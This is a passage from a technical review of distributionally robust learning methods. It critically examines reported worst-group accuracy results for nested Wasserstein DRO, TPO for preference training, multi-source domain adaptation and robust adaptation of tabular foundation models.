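Jo and colleagues also tested three other methods that use group labels. LISA blends pairs of training images, DFR refits the classifier on a balanced subsample, and PDE starts from a balanced subset and adds data in stages. Their worst-group accuracies on the original and altered data were:

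| Method | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA | 73.3 → 42.9 | 89.2 → 79.1 | 89.3 → 60.6 |
| DFR | 59.8 → 28.0 | 90.2 → 89.2 | 80.7 → 50.3 |
| PDE | 72.6 → 65.3 | 90.3 → 84.4 | 91.0 → 56.3 |

PDE has the highest worst-group accuracy of any method on the original CelebA, above the nested method's 90.4 per cent, but it loses almost 35 percentage points under the shift. The CelebA results fit the claim in Jo and colleagues' abstract that existing robust methods "consistently fail" under these shifts. The claim is too strong for Waterbirds, where Group DRO still classifies 91.7 per cent of the worst group correctly.

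### What the networks had already seen

The three alterations differ in how new the test images are to the network, because each changes one group and leaves the others alone.

In the Waterbirds training set, only the waterbirds on land are restricted to waterfowl, so the 1,057 waterbirds on water still include seabirds such as gulls and albatrosses. The network therefore trains on correctly labelled images of these species, none of them showing the birds on land. A model that doesn't rely on the background can recognise them at test time without any protection against within-group shifts, which may be why Group DRO loses so little here.

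On CelebA, the alteration creates a new spurious correlation among men between glasses and non-blond hair. The training set excludes blond men with glasses but keeps men with other hair colours who wear them, while all the blond men in the test set wear glasses. Group DRO cannot correct for this because it has no training images of blond men with glasses. The test is demanding, but it measures resistance to a second shortcut, which is more specific than resistance to within-group shifts in general.

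Only CMNIST has test images of a kind that no training group contains. But every rotated digit at test time has label 1, so a model that happens to assign unfamiliar shapes to label 1 scores well without recognising any of them, and one that assigns them to label 0 scores badly. The large spread between runs, 8.2 points for Group DRO and 11.1 for PDE, is consistent with scores that depend partly on this kind of luck. Rotating the red digits with label 0 as well would remove the problem, because no single label would then be right for all unfamiliar shapes.

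### How many blond men wear glasses?

The largest gain was measured on a small number of photographs. The original CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, and Jo and colleagues note that relatively few images in this group show glasses. They say they altered the split between training and test data, so they may have moved more photographs into the test group from elsewhere in the dataset.

The results imply a minimum size for the altered group. If it has n images and was the worst group in every run, an average over three runs is a multiple of 1/(3n). LISA averages 60.6 per cent and Group DRO 59.8, so the unrounded averages differ by at most 0.9 points. Two different multiples of 1/(3n) can be that close only if n is at least 38.

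With 38 images, an accuracy of 72 per cent has a standard error of about 7 points. With 180 images, it would be about 3 points. The reported spread of 2.0 points does not include this error, because the three runs use different random seeds but the same test images of men.

At the lower limit, the gain of 12.3 points amounts to fewer than five images. If two models disagreed on five images and were equally likely to be right on each, one of them would be right on all five one time in 16. With 180 images, the gain would amount to 22 images, which chance would rarely produce unless the models disagreed on many more. The direction of the result is plausible with either number of images, but its size is uncertain.

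### The cost to the other groups

On altered CelebA, the nested method's average accuracy is 1.1 points below Group DRO's. Blond men make up less than 1 per cent of the training data, so their gain raises the average by only about 0.1 points. The other three groups together must have lowered it by about 1.2 points.

A simple explanation is that the nested model predicts "blond" more often. This would help blond men with glasses and hurt people with darker hair, who make up 85 per cent of the training set. The method could cause this because it gives the smallest group the largest radius, which pushes the boundary between the classes away from that group, as in the earlier linear example with unequal radii.

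This kind of protection is legitimate, but Group DRO could provide it more simply. One could lower the threshold at which a trained Group DRO model predicts "blond" until its average accuracy also falls to 91.3, then compare the worst-group accuracies again. If most of the gap closed, the balls would have helped mainly by favouring the rare class. The published results include only worst-group and average accuracies, which are not enough to determine this.

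### Small gains on the unaltered data

On the three original datasets, the nested method leads Group DRO by 0.5, 0.2 and 1.1 points. Only the first of these reaches about two standard errors. Jo and colleagues also took most of the competing results on these datasets from earlier papers instead of running the methods themselves. Other papers give quite different figures for Group DRO:

| Source | Waterbirds | CelebA |
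|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |
| Wang and colleagues | 91.4 ± 1.1 | 88.9 ± 2.3 |
| Jeong and colleagues | 84.1 ± 2.4 | 85.7 ± 2.2 |

The last row comes from new runs with five seeds that Jeong, Kahng and Kim report in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. That paper's method gives each group its own classifier on top of shared features. The runs follow the protocol of Sagawa and colleagues with a strong ℓ2 penalty. Their Waterbirds figure is 6.5 points below the one Jo and colleagues use. This gap is more than thirty times the nested method's lead of 0.2 points.

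The middle row comes from Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), whose method, *ProME*, needs group labels only for validation data. They compare it with 13 earlier methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of online comments, and warn that these are reported comparisons, not controlled ones. The 13 methods do not include the nested method.

The comparison also depends on which version of DFR is used. Wang and colleagues list DFR at 92.9 per cent on Waterbirds, above the nested method's 90.8. Jo and colleagues list it at only 90.2 because they refit the classifier on training data, whereas the usual version uses the more balanced validation set. Their choice is reasonable because it gives every method the same training data, but access to validation data helps a lot when a group has only 56 training images. When Wang and colleagues refitted the classifier on their own network both ways, using validation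 data instead of training data raised worst-group accuracy by 18.7 points on Waterbirds but only 1.8 on CelebA, whose smallest group is much larger. A modeller with a balanced validation set may therefore gain more from using it for the final fit than from adding the inner balls.

It is unclear whether anyone has independently reproduced the results on the altered datasets. Jo and colleagues have published their code, which should make this fairly easy to do.

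### The comparison with a single ball

Jo and colleagues also trained networks on Waterbirds and CelebA against a single Wasserstein ball around the whole training distribution. They measured distance between features, as in the nested method, and kept the training settings the same. At every radius they tried, worst-group accuracy on the altered data was well below the nested method's 93.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 72.1 per cent on CelebA.

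Jo and colleagues suggest that the single ball performs worse because it does not allow for a large change in the group proportions, and because its one radius cannot allow small groups a larger shift than large ones. Both reasons are sound, but the comparison cannot separate them because it removes the free group weights and the unequal radii at the same time. It is also weak evidence about the inner balls, since Group DRO has none and reaches 91.7 per cent on altered Waterbirds. The identical settings may also favour the nested method, if Jo and colleagues originally tuned them for it.

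Two more runs would separate the explanations. One would use group DRO with the same radius in every group, to measure the effect of the inner balls without the 1/√n_g rule. The other would fix the group weights and keep the radii unequal, to measure the effect of the radii without the search for the worst group.

### Income data with an altered mix of education

Konti and colleagues used the Adult dataset, which records the age, occupation, education and other characteristics of 47,621 people. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The six groups combine three categories of race with the two income classes:

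| | Up to $50,000 | Over $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 30,301 | 10,485 |
| Black | 3,980 | 555 |
| Other | 1,799 | 501 |

They built training sets in which every level of education is equally common, and tested on people with the dataset's natural mix. All methods used the same small network, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The results in per cent, with the spread over ten seeds, were:

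| | ERM | Single-ball DRO | Group DRO | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 8.2 ± 2.2 | 2.9 ± 0.7 | 56.1 ± 3.9 | 61.3 ± 6.1 |
| Average over the six groups | 54.7 ± 1.0 | 51.7 ± 0.4 | 69.5 ± 2.7 | 71.5 ± 1.1 |
| Gap between best and worst group | 91.5 ± 2.4 | 97.1 ± 0.8 | 25.7 ± 7.9 | 19.3 ± 9.3 |

The average here counts each group equally, unlike the one in the image experiments, which helps to explain the low figures on the left. A model that predicts a low income for everyone is right in three groups and wrong in the other three, so it has a worst-group accuracy of 0, an average of 50 and a gap of 100. ERM and single-ball DRO come close to those figures. ERM is about 99.7 per cent accurate in its best group. If it is as accurate in the other low-income groups, its average means that it identifies only about one high earner in ten.

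Most of the improvement from ERM to Group DRO may have little to do with race. High earners are only 24 per cent of the dataset, and a baseline that gave the two income classes equal weight might achieve much of the same gain. Konti and colleagues did not include such a baseline, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain comes from treating the six groups separately.

The comparison between Group DRO and the nested method is more informative. The spreads of individual runs overlap, but the mean of ten runs is more precise than a single run. If the runs are independent, the difference of 5.2 points between the means has a standard error of about 2.3. This is moderate evidence of a real gain, though it doesn't account for how Konti and colleagues chose the penalty γ.

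### One run against the best of eleven

Konti and colleagues tried eleven values of γ, from 0.0001 to 8, and reported the best result. They don't name a separate validation set for this choice. Group DRO has no γ, so they are comparing its single result with the best of eleven, and some of the lead could be due to chance.

This effect is limited, because worst-group accuracy stayed above 58 per cent for every γ in the sweep, so even the worst choice beat Group DRO's 56.1. But with that choice the lead could be as small as 2 points, less than one standard error. The true gain may lie between those two figures or somewhat outside them.

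Konti and colleagues report the single-ball result at γ = 9, although their list of values stops at 8. This hardly affects the conclusion, because the single ball did badly throughout the sweep.

### Varying the share of educated people

In a second experiment, Konti and colleagues kept the same training design and varied the test population. They divided people at a fixed level of education and built test sets in which the more educated part made up anything from 10 to 90 per cent. Each method again appears at its best γ, where it has one. The approximate results across all the mixes were:

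| | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| ERM | below 10 |
| Group DRO | 40 to 45 |
| Nested | 60 to 63 |

The nested method's average accuracy stayed above 70 per cent throughout. Its lead over Group DRO was between 15 and 23 points, three to four times as large as in the first experiment. Nearly all of the increase came from Group DRO doing worse, with accuracy below 50 per cent in its worst group. The nested method scored about the same as before.

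Group DRO's figures in the two experiments are hard to reconcile. If the natural share of more educated people lies between 10 and 90 per cent, one of the mixes should roughly match the natural population, and Group DRO should score about 56 there. It scored no higher than 45 in any mix. Smaller test groups could explain part of the drop, because the lowest of six noisy accuracies tends to be lower than the lowest of six precise ones. But the same noise should have lowered the nested method's score too. Until someone explains the difference, it is safer to judge the size of the gain from the first experiment.

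Both experiments also test an unusual within-group shift. Every education level in the test data also appears in the training data, but in different proportions. If a group is large enough to include every level, reweighting its training examples can reproduce the new mix, so a KL ball could contain it. A method that reweights examples within each group would be the natural competitor, but neither experiment includes one. The direction of the shift is also unusual, because the training data contain the altered mix, whereas in practice a model would learn from the natural population and then be applied to an altered one.

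### Were the test populations inside the balls?

Neither study reports the distance between its training and test groups, so the accuracies alone do not show that the guarantee of distributionally robust optimisation applied.

For the image datasets, the ball around the training sample probably did not contain the test sample. The radius for the smallest group was at most 0.376, measured between vectors of 2,048 features. Two images that differ by 0.01 in every feature are 0.01 × √2048 ≈ 0.45 apart. A ball of order infinity requires every seabird to have a waterfowl within the radius, which is unlikely unless training shrinks the features drastically. One could check this by computing the distance from each test image in the altered group to the nearest training image of that group. If any of these distances exceeds the radius, the test sample is outside the ball.

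The income experiment may have the opposite problem, a ball that is too large. At γ = 0.0001, the inner search can move a person's education by several standard deviations if the loss is steep enough. A ball that large could easily contain the natural mix of education levels, but it would also contain many populations very different from it. Education is a single ordered quantity, so a few lines of code could measure how far its distribution moved within each group.

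### Could ordinary regularisation explain the gains?

If the test population lies outside the ball, the guarantee can't explain the improvement. The most likely explanation is regularisation, since the perturbation acts much like a gradient penalty and Group DRO needs regularisation with large networks.

The tuning on CelebA makes this a serious possibility. Jo and colleagues tried ℓ2 penalties of 0.0001, 0.01 and 1, but not 0.1, the value with which Sagawa and colleagues got Group DRO to work on this dataset. If Jo and colleagues gave Group DRO the same choice of penalties as the nested method, they never ran it with 0.1 on the altered data, where the gap between the two methods is largest.

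The nested method also had an advantage in tuning for the shift. Jo and colleagues chose its radius using artificial within-group shifts, and the other settings by ordinary worst-group accuracy on validation data. Group DRO has no radius, so they tuned none of its settings on the artificial shifts, although they could have tuned its ℓ2 penalty, stopping time and adjustment C this way.

With the learning rate and ℓ2 penalty fixed, worst-group accuracy on the altered data rose with ε. This is the best evidence that the perturbation itself helps, since it makes it unlikely that the whole gain comes from a lucky choice of those two settings. However, Group DRO might do as well with a better ℓ2 penalty, because a perturbation can make up for a penalty that is too weak.

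Jo and colleagues also show heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced each prediction. For the blond men with glasses, Group DRO's heatmaps concentrate on the face or the glasses, while the nested method's heatmaps highlight the hair. For the seabirds, the nested method's heatmaps cover more of the bird, including the wings, beak and feet. This fits the idea that the nested method relies less on the new shortcut. But all the examples are images that Group DRO got wrong and the nested method got right, so they don't show how common such differences are.

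A more direct test would replace the worst-case perturbation with a random one of the same length. If random perturbations worked as well, the search for the worst case would be unnecessary. Comparing both versions with a Group DRO model tuned over a finer grid of ℓ2 penalties would show how much the inner balls add beyond ordinary regularisation.

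## Separating shifts in inputs from shifts in labels

A ball around a group's distribution uses one radius to limit changes in both the inputs and the correct label for a given input. For example, a hospital may start to see older patients, or its doctors may start to read the same scan differently. Knowing how likely one change is doesn't help much in estimating how likely the other is, so several methods from 2026 give each its own radius.

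### One limit for inputs, another for labels

The distribution of group g is the product of an input distribution and a conditional distribution, which gives the probability of each label once the input is known:

P_g(x, y) = P_g(x) P_g(y | x)

An adversary limited to a Wasserstein ball can change the conditional distribution of labels given inputs, even if it cannot change any example's label. Suppose half of a group's inputs are at 0 and half at 1, and label 1 has probability 0.1 at input 0 and 0.9 at input 1. The adversary takes the 5 per cent of examples with input 0 and label 1 and moves them to input 1. This shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein-1 distance of only 0.05, but it lowers the probability of label 1 at input 0 from 0.1 to zero.

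The alternative is to build each Q_g from two parts with separate limits:

d_X(Q_g(x), P_g(x)) ≤ ε_g^X, and d_Y(Q_g(· | x), P_g(· | x)) ≤ ε_g^Y for every x

The limit on the labels at x is the same whatever inputs the adversary chooses. The worst labels can therefore be found first, separately for each input:

ψ_g(x) = sup { E[ℓ(θ; x, y)] : y follows an allowed Q_g(· | x) }

The robust group loss is then the largest average of ψ_g(x) over the allowed input distributions. The group weights come last, as in the nested set. Jian and Yang call a set with this property rectangular.

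For example, suppose a model misclassifies 10 per cent of easy inputs and 30 per cent of hard ones, and each kind makes up half the group. If the adversary can change the label probabilities by 0.05 in total variation, the error rates rise to 15 and 35 per cent. If it can also turn 20 per cent of the group from easy inputs into hard ones, the overall error rate is 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 29 per cent, up from 20 per cent.

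Separating the two kinds of shift requires the conditional distribution of labels at inputs that aren't in the sample. The modeller has to assume or estimate this distribution, and the methods below do so in different ways.

### Direct preference optimisation and TPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on human preferences. Each example has a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Let π_θ(y | x) be the probability that the model gives response y, and π_ref the same for a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training. The margin is

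m = b [ log(π_θ(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)) − log(π_θ(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)) ]

where b is a positive constant. The loss is φ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)), so training raises the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

In TPO, the method of Jian and Yang, the observed data are the prompts, the pairs of responses, the preferences and the group of each example. The group weights are uncertain within a total variation of ρ, the prompts within ε_g^X, and the preferences within ε_g^Y. The pair of responses for each prompt stays fixed.

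The worst case for the preferences has a simple formula. The adversary can reverse each preference with a probability of up to ε_g^Y. A reversal changes the loss from φ(m) to φ(−m), which is higher by exactly m, so the worst-case loss is

φ(m) + ε_g^Y max(m, 0)

The ordinary DPO loss always falls as the margin grows. The new loss has its minimum at m = log((1 − ε_g^Y)/ε_g^Y), which is 2.2 for a radius of 0.1. At that margin, the model gives the preferred response a 0.9 probability of winning. For positive margins, the formula is the same as label smoothing, a common regularisation method that would treat each preference as 90 per cent certain at this radius.

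TPO shifts prompts by moving their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the model. The transport cost is half the squared distance. Training alternates between updating the data, the group weights and the model, as in the earlier methods for neural networks. The gradient steps on the prompts increase the worst-case preference loss minus γ_g‖δ‖²/2, where δ is the movement and γ_g is a fixed penalty weight. If δ is longer than √(2ε_g^X), the algorithm shortens it to that length. After each update of the group weights, the algorithm projects them back to within ρ of the training proportions.

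Unlike the method of Konti and colleagues, TPO keeps the term γ_gε_g^X when it compares groups. But it limits each prompt separately, while the ball in its definition limits only the average cost. The training objective is an upper bound on the loss when every prompt stays within its own limit. However, it can be lower than the worst loss in the ball, because the ball also lets the adversary move a few prompts a long way.

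If ε_g^X and ε_g^Y are zero for every group, TPO becomes Group DRO with limited weights. It becomes ordinary Group DRO if ρ is also large enough for the adversary to put all the weight on any group.

Jian and Yang also prove that the trained parameters approach the best ones at a rate of n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the smallest group. Halving the error takes about 16 times as many examples in that group. The theorem covers models that are linear in fixed features, apart from a final normalisation, but not the full networks used in the experiments.

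### Which part of TPO helps?

The main experiments use short social-media texts. A language model completed the first few words of each text eight times, and a second model scored the completions for fear and anger. The highest-scoring completion became the preferred response, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Clustering the embeddings gave six groups.

Jian and Yang then built four shifted test sets. One gives all groups equal shares, while in training they range from 40 to 3 per cent. Another replaces up to one word per prompt with a synonym. A third raises the weight of anger in the score from 0.2 to 0.8, and the last combines all three changes. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, the worst-group accuracies in per cent, averaged over the four test sets, are:

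| Training | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO | 76.9 |
| TPO, group weights only | 77.6 |
| TPO, preferences only | 78.5 |
| WDPO, a single Wasserstein ball | 80.3 |
| TPO, prompts only | 81.0 |
| TPO, all three | 81.6 |

Perturbing the prompts alone gives 4.1 of the 4.7 points that TPO gains over DPO. It does best even when the preferences change, scoring 83.0 per cent compared with 80.0 for the version that protects only against changed preferences. So the results support perturbing prompts more than they support the idea that each radius protects against its own kind of shift. On three other models, full TPO gained 0.5, 3.3 and 4.7 points over DPO.

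These figures are noisy. TPO's worst-group accuracy is 85.1 per cent on the unshifted test set and 81.7 per cent on the one with equal groups, even though changing the group proportions cannot change a model's accuracy within a group. The choice of test examples alone can apparently change worst-group accuracy by more than three points, although all methods share the same test sets.

The test populations also fall outside the ambiguity set. The total variation distance between equal group shares and the training shares is 0.32, but the largest ρ in the search was 0.2. If the new anger score was also used to choose the preferred and rejected test responses, the third shift also changed the response pairs, which TPO holds fixed.

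It is unclear how much the prompt radius itself matters. The experiments used one gradient step of size 0.001, while the limits on δ ranged from 0.014 to 0.14. A prompt reaches even the smallest limit only if the gradient's norm is at least 14. Jian and Yang found that accuracy first rose with the radius and then levelled off, as it would if the step size, rather than the radius, had begun to limit the prompt.

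A test with deliberately reversed training preferences gives more direct evidence about the preference radius, because the other two parts of TPO were switched off. TPO did best at high reversal rates when the reversals targeted the clearest preferences, but rDPO, a method that corrects for random reversals, did best when they were random. On a set of six general benchmarks, a one-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 28.3 per cent with DPO and 28.8 with TPO, a difference too small to be strong evidence without a measure of spread.

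### Classification with labels from several sources

In unsupervised domain adaptation, the modeller has labelled data from one or more sources and only unlabelled inputs from the target, the population where the model will be used. Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, presented at ICLR 2026, split the uncertainty accordingly. The target inputs are observed but may be few, so their distribution can move within a Wasserstein ball of order infinity. The target labels are unknown, so their conditional distribution can be any nearby mixture of those estimated from the sources:

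Q(y | x) = Σ_k β_k P̂_k(y | x), with ‖β − β̄‖ ≤ ε₂

Here P̂_k is the estimate from source k, and β̄ gives every source the same weight.

This differs from mixing whole group distributions because the weights β are the same at every input. Suppose one hospital treats only patients under 50 and another treats only older patients. In a population that combines them, the label for a patient aged 30 follows the first hospital's conditional distribution, and the label for a patient aged 70 follows the second's. The nested set contains this population. If the two hospitals' estimates disagree at both ages, no single β gives the right conditional distribution at both.

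The worst mixture also tends to give uncertain predictions. If the weights are unrestricted, the inputs don't move and the model can output any probabilities, the robust solution is the mixture whose predictions are most uncertain on average. This is because the cross-entropy loss against a mixture is smallest when the model reproduces that mixture, and the remaining loss is the mixture's entropy. If one source gives every target image a 0.9 probability of being a waterbird and the other gives 0.3, the adversary mixes them to get 0.5, and the model learns 0.5. With a limit of ε₂ = 0.2, the adversary can get no closer than 0.515. The robust model in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* is also a weighted average of the sources' conditional models, although its criterion is explained variance.

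The training algorithm moves the features of a target image, shifts weight towards the source conditionals with the highest loss, and updates the classifier. A moved image keeps its original label probabilities, although by Kim and colleagues' definition it should have those of its new location. They state that the resulting objective is an upper bound on the worst case over their set, but this does not hold in general. Suppose the only source gives the first class a probability of 0.9 at a target image and 0.5 at a second point within the radius, and the model predicts 0.9 everywhere within that radius. The algorithm's loss is then 0.33, but the loss at the second point, using that point's own label probabilities, is 1.20.

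### Targets with only one label

Kim and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds, CelebA and CMNIST by using the smallest group as the target and the other three as the source. They drew ten random subsamples from the source and treated them as ten sources. The accuracies on the target, in per cent, are:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM on the source | 48.4 | 35.5 | 0.9 |
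| Group DRO on the source | 61.4 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| Mixed conditionals, tuned with target labels | 87.3 | 85.0 | 7.5 |
| Mixed conditionals, tuned without target labels | 83.3 | 76.0 | 4.9 |

The gains on Waterbirds and CelebA are large, but all the images in each target set have the same label. A model that called every image a waterbird would score 100 per cent on the Waterbirds target. Tuning with target labels favours settings that make the model predict that label often. This cannot explain the whole gain, because the version tuned without target labels is also far ahead. But the target accuracy does not measure how many landbirds the model now gets wrong.

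The result on CMNIST is far below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. Every source digit with the target's colour has the opposite label. All ten subsamples share this pattern, so mixing their conditionals offers little protection against the resulting error.

The digit experiments are a fairer test because their targets contain all ten digits. In the move from house numbers to handwritten digits, with ten unlabelled images per digit, the best version of the method reached 91.3 per cent accuracy, against 66.8 for the best competing method. It also used ten labelled target images per digit to choose its settings, and reached 85.1 per cent without them. In the move from postal digits to another handwritten set, tuning without target labels reduced its lead to 0.6 points, well within the spread between runs.

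### Tables without group labels

A tabular foundation model is a network trained in advance on many tables. Given labelled rows as context, it predicts the label of a new row without further training. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) adapts such models with a method called DR-TFM. The method trains only a small component that adjusts the attention weight on each context row when the model predicts a new row's label. In TabPFN, the paper's main example, this component makes up 0.016 per cent of the parameters.

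The labelled training rows are observed, but their groups are not. DR-TFM has two versions with different ambiguity sets:

- **Estimated groups (GR):** It clusters the rows of each class by their embeddings and applies Group DRO to the clusters. Only the proportions of the clusters are uncertain.
- **Mixed conditionals (MS):** It gives TabPFN different subsets of the rows as context, which produces several conditional distributions. Their mixture is uncertain, and the inputs can move within a ball around held-out training rows.

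The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on five datasets and on ACS Income, which is census data from three US states:

| | Five datasets | Income, same state | Income, another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 47.9 | 66.8 | 64.2 |
| TabPFN, ordinary fine-tuning | 48.0 | 67.5 | 64.3 |
| DR-TFM, estimated groups | 72.6 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| DR-TFM, mixed conditionals | 69.3 | 71.2 | 71.9 |

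Mixed conditionals did better in all three transfers between states, by 2.5 to 4.1 points. This fits the purpose of the split, since the link between a person's characteristics and income can differ between states. But GR trains on the recorded labels while MS trains on TabPFN's predictions, so we can't tell from this comparison whether uncertainty about the conditional distribution caused the difference.

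Adaptation did not always help, either. When the training and test data both came from Massachusetts, unadapted TabPFN had a worst-group accuracy of 77.0 per cent, compared with 70.9 for GR and 72.8 for MS. It also scored higher than both when the test data came from Michigan instead.

The training objective mattered more than which parameters were updated. On the five datasets, updating the whole network raised worst-group accuracy to only 48.0 per cent with ERM, but to 69.0 per cent with Group DRO on the estimated groups. Updating only the small component with the same Group DRO training gave 72.6 per cent.

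### When inputs and labels change together

Independent limits can make the worst case far too pessimistic if changes in inputs and labels are linked. Suppose a clinic wants to predict who has flu:

| | Patients with a cough | Share of these with flu |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Winter | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |

Assume that patients without a cough never have flu and the model always gets them right. If the limits are just wide enough to include both seasons, they also allow a population that never occurs, in which half the patients cough but only 10 per cent of those who cough have flu.

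Let q be the probability that the model predicts flu for a patient with a cough. The resulting error rates, in per cent of all patients, are:

| q | Summer | Winter | Worst case with independent limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 0.92 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 41.7 |
| 1 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 45.0 |

Training with independent limits gives q = 0.5, so the model guesses at random whether a coughing patient has flu. Its error rate in winter is three times as high as necessary. Group DRO with summer and winter as the two groups gives q = 0.92, because it keeps each season's inputs and labels together.

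Giving inputs and labels a shared budget would not solve the problem. A budget large enough to cover the full change in both coughs and flu from summer to winter also allows the change in coughs without the change in flu. Ruling out that combination requires data or knowledge about which changes occur together, such as past records from both seasons.
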